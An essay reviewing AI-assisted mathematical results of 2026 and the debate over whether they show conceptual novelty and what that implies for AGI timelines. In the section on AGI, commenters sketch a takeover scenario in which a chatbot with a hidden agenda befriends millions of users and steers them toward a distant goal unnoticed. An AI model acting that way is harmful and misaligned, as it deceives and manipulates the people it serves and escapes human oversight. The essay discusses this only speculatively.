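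On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's claim that almost all came from a single agent working from a single prompt. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. One result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of it as "complete science fiction".

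Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with internal Claude models. The Lean community certified it the next day. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, which tightly constrains how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude worked less autonomously than in the unit distance result, because Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

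On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asked whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published that month by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

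Results outside mathematics are harder to check this firmly. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes laboratory tests of new proteins that OpenAI's general-purpose models designed to bind to chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, and some showed evidence of binding for each of five targets. Unutmaz's T-cell idea never had a physical test of this kind. However, specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, and a protein that binds is still a long way from being a medicine.

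Discoveries in software security are more modest but can be checked more reliably, because the people who maintain a program can confirm that a flaw is real. The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, credits AI with finding at least 18 of the 39.

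### How often it happens

These discoveries do not settle Ruthenis's question of whether LLMs produce and recognise insights at least as often as human scientists do, because companies announce their successes but not their failures. When OpenAI published ten mathematical advances on 1 August and put the cost of each at under $2,000, Willison remarked that there was no information on how many other problems OpenAI had spent the same amount on without success.

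The October release was more informative because its success rate can be estimated. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a rate of a little over 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%.

In a note of August 2026, METR used public records to check whether the pace of discovery had changed. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, although the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly. In mathematics it found a likely acceleration that is hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics preprints nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Across five well-known lists of open problems, AI had helped to settle only three problems in 2026. METR found no clear acceleration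 in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including a chess engine, a file-compression prize and a race to train a small language model quickly.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran a controlled test. Bloom picked the most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, which gave 68 conjectures. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), and the other four models resolved none. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, a solution costs about $10,000, which is not much for a result that would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

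They then made further attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets, which brought the number of solved problems to five. One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". All the attempts, including the first run, cost more than $220,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others. Luck would have spread the successes more evenly, so it seems that the model can solve some of the problems Bloom selected but not most of them.

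In October, First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most twelve pages each. GPT-6 Astra got seven right with no human input, for $36 in total. A more elaborate system built on the same model got nine right.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the six months before December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up almost the same share, 21%, in the October release. djbinder made the comparison to test the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Timothy Gowers, one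 of the nine mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, had a similar thought when he felt relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

A score of 3% and a count of 32 in 100 can both be right because they measure different things. Adamczewski and Bloom measured what one model can do with a small fixed budget on problems that were still unsolved in August, which excluded any that AI had already solved. djbinder counted what everyone together had achieved at any cost, including with unreleased models and often with a mathematician's help. Fame also makes a problem on djbinder's list more likely to be solved, since companies have good reason to spend heavily on well-known problems. METR's data end in August, before the October release and the Riemann proof, and its lists of problems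 are so short that a few solutions hardly change the slope.

The flat optimisation series are harder to explain away. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI in those areas, that the tasks may suit LLMs less well, or that companies may be keeping improvements secret. Secrecy is plausible for AI training methods, which are worth a lot of money, but less plausible for a chess engine that anyone can download.

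Mathematicians and LLMs together now work far faster on famous open problems than mathematicians ever did alone. Lean also meets much of Ruthenis's demand that the system recognise its own successes, because a proof checker can reject a wrong proof without an expert. It doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth having, which people had already judged when they put the problems on their lists. Adamczewski and Bloom make the same point about their benchmark, which tests whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find them. The rate question is still open in most of science, which has no equivalent of Lean.

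## Whether the discoveries contain new concepts, and what that implies for AGI

Wyeth had inferred from the lack of discoveries that LLMs were missing some mental function, and that AGI was therefore a long way off. One commenter thought the function would appear by itself. The commenter argued that LLMs could already solve new problems when a user did the groundwork and asked the right question, so they only had to learn to do both themselves. If developers trained a model on open mathematical problems and rewarded it for proofs that passed a proof checker, it would fail at most of them until it learned to try simpler cases and related problems first. Some of these would be new and interesting in themselves, so the model would have learned to pose questions even though it was trained only to answer them.

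Wyeth replied that conceptual insight doesn't generally come from accumulating small steps, so a model's ability to make a little progress doesn't mean it could go any distance by repeating the process. Wyeth also rejected the argument's premise, and did not think LLMs could solve difficult new problems unless the groundwork included a nearly complete solution. Another participant pointed out that an ability does not appear just because it would be useful, giving the example of telepathy, which would help with social life but has not evolved.

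Wyeth was wrong about the starting point, since nobody gave OpenAI's model a nearly complete solution to the unit distance problem. The objection about small steps is harder to dismiss. A model can use a proof checker to confirm that it has reached a theorem stated in advance, but a commenter in the thread asked how it could learn that a whole framework, such as category theory, is worth having. The same commenter thought reasoning models could realistically help mathematicians test conjectures faster. They might also solve famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, which the commenter called very speculative, and mathematicians might then find hints of new paradigms in the proofs. OpenAI's model has since solved a famous problem, the unit distance problem, and the debate is now about whether such proofs contain those hints.

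### Gwern's daydreaming loop

In July 2025 the essayist Gwern suggested in *LLM Daydreaming* that LLMs lack a different function. An LLM in ordinary use is frozen, so it can't learn from its own thoughts, and Gwern knew of no person with that kind of amnesia who had produced a major novelty. People also keep thinking when they aren't working on anything, and can have an idea about something they last considered decades ago, whereas an LLM thinks only when someone prompts it.

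As a remedy, Gwern proposed a background loop that picks two facts at random from a store, prompts a model to look for a connection that isn't obvious, and has a second model judge the result. Good results go back into the store, where they can be combined with other facts, so the loop never has to process three at once. The scheme relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. It would also be expensive, because a store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless. Gwern guessed that users might have to pay up to twenty times as much.

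The unit distance result did not need such a loop. A general-purpose model that was given the problem connected plane geometry with the theory of number fields, the kind of distant pair that Gwern thought LLMs would miss. Models can evidently find such connections by reasoning at length about a question. But Gwern wanted the loop for connections that nobody would know to ask about, and the famous results of 2026 all answer questions that mathematicians had posed, often decades earlier. Those results therefore provide little evidence about whether LLMs need something like daydreaming to find questions of their own.

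### Ruthenis's argument from stale concepts

Ruthenis returned to the subject in a short LessWrong post in the autumn of 2026. By then OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, but the Riemann proof had not yet appeared. Ruthenis accepted that current methods could produce unboundedly superhuman hacking and "workmanlike" mathematics, and that the economic effects might rival the industrial revolution, but denied that these methods would lead to unbounded progress in every field.

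Ruthenis starts with four ways to improve models. Larger models are better at almost everything, but companies can't quickly make them much larger. Better data come from skilled people paid to write them, so the data improve only as fast as people can work. Better algorithms contribute little. That leaves reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward depends on an automatic check. It can keep improving a model without more human labour, but only at tasks that a computer can check, and Ruthenis holds that the gains don't carry over to other tasks.

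Ruthenis doubts that RLVR would produce models that improve their successors without limit, even though AI research is fairly easy to check. In Ruthenis's view, it would produce models that are very good at today's kind of AI research. They would reach the end of the current approach sooner, which leads to superintelligence only if the current approach leads there anyway.

Mathematics is the test case because results are easiest to check there and companies have pushed hardest on it. Ruthenis judged every AI result so far to be "conceptually stale". That included the Navier–Stokes result, which Ruthenis considered a laborious and tricky construction using known approaches and pieces. In Ruthenis's view, none resembled move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that experts first took for a mistake.

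Ruthenis then considers the objection that if a problem can be solved only with a new concept, a model that trains on it for long enough will find the concept. Ruthenis is inclined to agree, but a random generator of proofs would also find it eventually, so the relevant test is whether the model can do so in a feasible amount of time. Ruthenis judges this by the order of events. New concepts can be small, so if concepts and constructions came from the same ability, small new concepts should have appeared well before a construction as big as Navier–Stokes, and Ruthenis had seen none.

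If Ruthenis is right, models will get better at conceptual work only as fast as companies can collect examples of good taste from scientists, and will level off at about the standard of the best humans. If not, the consequences go well beyond mathematics, because a model that invents concepts freely could invent a successor to the present kind of AI. Ruthenis thinks the evidence favours the first possibility, but doubts that the distinction between "novel" and "stale" is the one that matters.

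Ruthenis was too sweeping in calling all the results counterexamples or similar constructions, since djbinder counted only a fifth of the AI results on well-known problems as counterexamples. The argument from order is better, but a single small concept from an LLM would seriously weaken it.

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an August 2026 essay, gives a similar account of the evidence. Some AI results are counterexamples, others apply existing techniques that experts on the problem didn't know or didn't think to use, and none required an extensive new theory. But its two authors count choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection as forms of creativity. They are confident that AI will one day develop new theories, and guess that it will be "sooner rather than later". They agree with Ruthenis about what AI had done by then but not about what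 it will do, so calling that work "stale" doesn't settle the forecast.

A commenter under Ruthenis's post suggested a way to tell whether a discovery contains new concepts. A mathematician who enters an unfamiliar field spends weeks or months confused, and comes out with new ways of thinking and usually a new vocabulary. The commenter called this "building new knowledge", as opposed to learning a fact that fits into what one already knows, such as the name of Uzbekistan's energy minister. The commenter argued that when the best mathematicians do great work, everyone else has to build new knowledge to follow it. With AI results, by contrast, people with the right background understand at once what the model did, unless the company hides the reasoning or explains it badly.

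### Erdős problem 1196

A result from the spring of 2026 puts both Ruthenis's argument and this criterion to the test. A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the whole numbers from 101 to 200. Mathematicians measure the size of a primitive set A, leaving out the trivial set {1}, by

$$f(A)=\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{a\log a}.$$

The sum is about 1.64 for the primes, and Jared Lichtman proved as a doctoral student that no primitive set has a larger one. Problem 1196, which Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi posed in 1966, concerns primitive sets whose members are all at least x. They conjectured that the largest possible sum falls to 1 as x grows. Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, had also proved the best previous upper bound, about 1.40.

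Erdős began work on the subject in 1935 by turning the sum into a question of probability. He assigned a family of multiples to each member a of the set, made by multiplying a only by primes at least as large as its own largest prime factor. In a primitive set, these families don't overlap, so the chances that a random whole number falls into each one add up to at most 1. Converting those chances back into the terms 1/(a log a) loses a factor of up to about 1.78, and later work, including Lichtman's, reduced the loss without removing it.

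GPT-5.4 Pro never made the move to probability. It used the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool in the study of primes, which equals log p when q is a power of the prime p and 0 for every other q. Adding it up over the divisors of n gives

$$\sum_{q\mid n}\Lambda(q)=\log n.$$

The shares Λ(q)/log n therefore add up to 1, so one can use them to divide whatever is at n among the smaller numbers n/q. From 12, about 28% goes to 6, 28% to 3 and 44% to 4. The older approach in effect always removes the largest prime factor, which sends everything from 12 to 4.

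*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) shows how this leads to the conjecture. The argument can be pictured as water flowing from each number to its divisors in these shares. An amount 1/(n log n) flows out of n, and almost exactly the same amount flows in from the multiples of n. Each drop moves only from a number to one of its divisors, so it can meet at most one member of a primitive set. All the water that passes through the set must later cross below x, and the total that crosses is 1 plus an error of order 1/log x, so the sum f(A) can be no larger than that.

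Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that everyone had overlooked because of taste and convention. He explained that switching to probability was so natural for people that they missed the option of staying with the original sum.

Lichtman and Terence Tao are among the paper's eight authors, as are Barreto and Price, the hobbyists who solved Problem 728. Alexeev and colleagues say the new method was "suggested from output of GPT-5.4 Pro" and that the literature seems to have overlooked it since 1935. They use it to prove a second conjecture from 1966, give a shorter proof of Lichtman's doctoral theorem, and settle a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had regarded as a master theorem for the area. Przemek Chojecki used similar methods, with GPT-5.4, to answer another of Erdős's questions. The new method does not recover the sharpest known form of one classical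 bound, and it is hard to apply to a related problem about real numbers, which have no comparable structure of divisors.

According to their disclosure, the model found the first proof of Problem 1196 in an autonomous run, and a similar run proved the other 1966 conjecture. For the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, people contributed the downward chain of divisors and suggested two of the key lemmas. People also wrote and checked all the final proofs. Tao thought the AI-generated paper had "inadvertently" revealed a tighter link between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes, which are random walks without memory, than anyone had made explicit. He considered that link a contribution well beyond the one problem. The model's task was only to prove a conjecture, and people saw that the proof contained a general method.

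When a LessWrong user called the proof a breakthrough, another replied that Lichtman still described it as "clever" and not "original". A third defended the distinction, arguing that mathematicians also invent definitions and formalisms and that "original" can reasonably be reserved for work that does so. GPT-5.4 Pro defined nothing new, since the von Mangoldt function it used dates from the nineteenth century. Specialists also understood the argument quickly, so the result probably fails the criterion of building new knowledge.

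But if conceptual novelty includes a new method that others must learn, the Problem 1196 result has it, since others learned the method and proved more theorems with it. The result is also small, which is a problem for Ruthenis's argument from the absence of even small conceptual insights. It appeared months before Navier–Stokes, which is the order Ruthenis said to expect if there were a single ability. The argument survives if a conceptual insight must be a new definition or theory, but then the missing insights are no longer small. A sceptic in another LessWrong discussion had said it would be surprising, even alarming, if mathematicians began taking lots of concepts directly from LLMs' reasoning and using them in further theory. Problem 1196 is one such case, or nearly one, which is far fewer than the sceptic described.

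### The proofs of November and December

The Riemann hypothesis should have been a better test. In March 2026 Tao told Patel that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are "pretty sure" that a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, cites that remark in discussing the proof and reports that nobody could yet say whether the proof contains ideas useful elsewhere, because it was so long, broad and rough.

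According to Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in a simpler setting and then moved the search to another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considers crucial. That sounds more like Tao's new connection than a new type of mathematics.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him alongside a lecture in which Tao asked mathematicians to put less weight on being first and more on digesting proofs, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further, arguing that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were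 only ever the residue. By that measure, the 17 million lines had produced very little when they appeared. They also expose a flaw in the criterion of building new knowledge, because reading them would be a terrible slog, and bad exposition can cause that as easily as deep ideas can.

Williams reports that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. If it holds up, they may soon be able to compare it with Claude's work and see whether Masullo needed concepts that Claude managed without. The invariant subspace paper is so short that specialists should be able to judge its ideas much sooner. It gives a counterexample, the kind of result Ruthenis expects from LLMs, but that alone doesn't settle whether the construction contains a new idea.

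### What follows for AGI

Wyeth gave up the long timeline before giving up the claim about insights. In early 2026, Wyeth conceded a bet on AI progress after Claude Opus 4.6 scored surprisingly well, and wrote that very short timelines were now more likely than not. Wyeth had underestimated how far reasoning models would scale, and had doubted that reinforcement learning would work with the same techniques as text prediction. But in another comment Wyeth saw no "very convincing original insights from LLMs", and allowed that the scepticism of early 2025 might turn out to be right. Wyeth added that it would be hard to know how good the models were at mathematics without using them until they began to solve seriously hard problems in one shot, which OpenAI's model did in May.

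The absence of insights was not a crux for Wyeth in the end. Wyeth's forecast changed while insights were still absent, mostly because of evidence about how reliably companies could turn money into more capable models.

AGI must by definition be able to form new concepts, because people do, but several people who replied to Ruthenis questioned whether an AI would need that ability to be dangerous. The commenter who proposed the criterion of building new knowledge wasn't sure that an AI would need any new concept to cause human extinction, since LLMs have absorbed almost every concept that people have ever had. For example, a chatbot with a hidden agenda could befriend millions of users and occasionally suggest actions to them. Another reader disagreed, estimating that well over 90% of their own intellectual work was conceptually novel and arguing that seizing control of the world would surely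 require some novel work of that kind.

Ruthenis conceded that the chatbot was possible, but thought the hard part would be coordinating all those favours towards a distant goal without anyone noticing. That takes long-term strategy and the ability to stay on track, which RLVR may not teach. Ruthenis expected such an attempt to end in a major disaster, something like an enormous AI cult, rather than extinction. A reader replied that the Navier–Stokes result had needed thousands of agents to stay coordinated on one long project, so RLVR may already be teaching some of these skills. The point is fair, although a mathematical project has a fixed goal and no opponents.

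Another commenter accepted nearly all of Ruthenis's premises but rejected the reassuring conclusion. The commenter argued that even if LLMs never invent their own successor, people will use them to build one, and that far more people now work on AI than when researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. In the commenter's view, the limits of LLMs might delay that successor, but even a decade's delay would be an optimistic estimate.

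Patel, whose 2023 puzzle about memorised knowledge started the discussion, has changed position the most. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Ruthenis could accept the first forecast, since current AI research is easy to check. The second holds only if the skill carries over to fields without a proof checker, or if automated researchers find an approach that works in those fields.

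Williams doubts that anyone knows whether it will carry over, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029, about two years away. His median date for full automation was 2040. His forecast is much closer to Patel's than Wyeth's early-2025 forecast of "decades" was.

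### A test with one textbook

One reader of Ruthenis's post proposed an experiment that would not depend on mathematicians' opinions of what counts as new. Developers would remove everything about some conceptually deep subject, such as general relativity, from the training data, but could make the model as large and well trained as they liked. They would then give it one textbook on the subject, let it study by any method, and set it research tasks that a competent graduate assistant could do. The reader expected an LLM to look up methods and carry out calculations but fail at the hard part, finding the right conceptual setup for a problem.

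Success would show that an LLM can build new knowledge in the commenter's sense, from about as much text as a student gets. That would be strong evidence against the idea that LLMs can use only concepts that appear thousands of times in their training data. It would not show that a model can *invent* such a concept, because the book would contain Einstein's ideas. To test invention, developers would have to withhold the book as well and supply only the physics that Einstein had.

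A failure would be harder to interpret, because it would fit both Gwern's point about frozen models and Ruthenis's about concepts. Letting the model train on its own notes from the textbook would help to separate the two. The comparison with students is also not quite fair, because students have teachers and years of practice. Removing every trace of relativity from the training data would be difficult, since it turns up in everything from astronomy papers to explanations of satellite navigation, and nobody can remove it from a commercial model that is already trained. The reader suggested that researchers might train a smaller open model themselves, but if a small model failed, a large one might still succeed.
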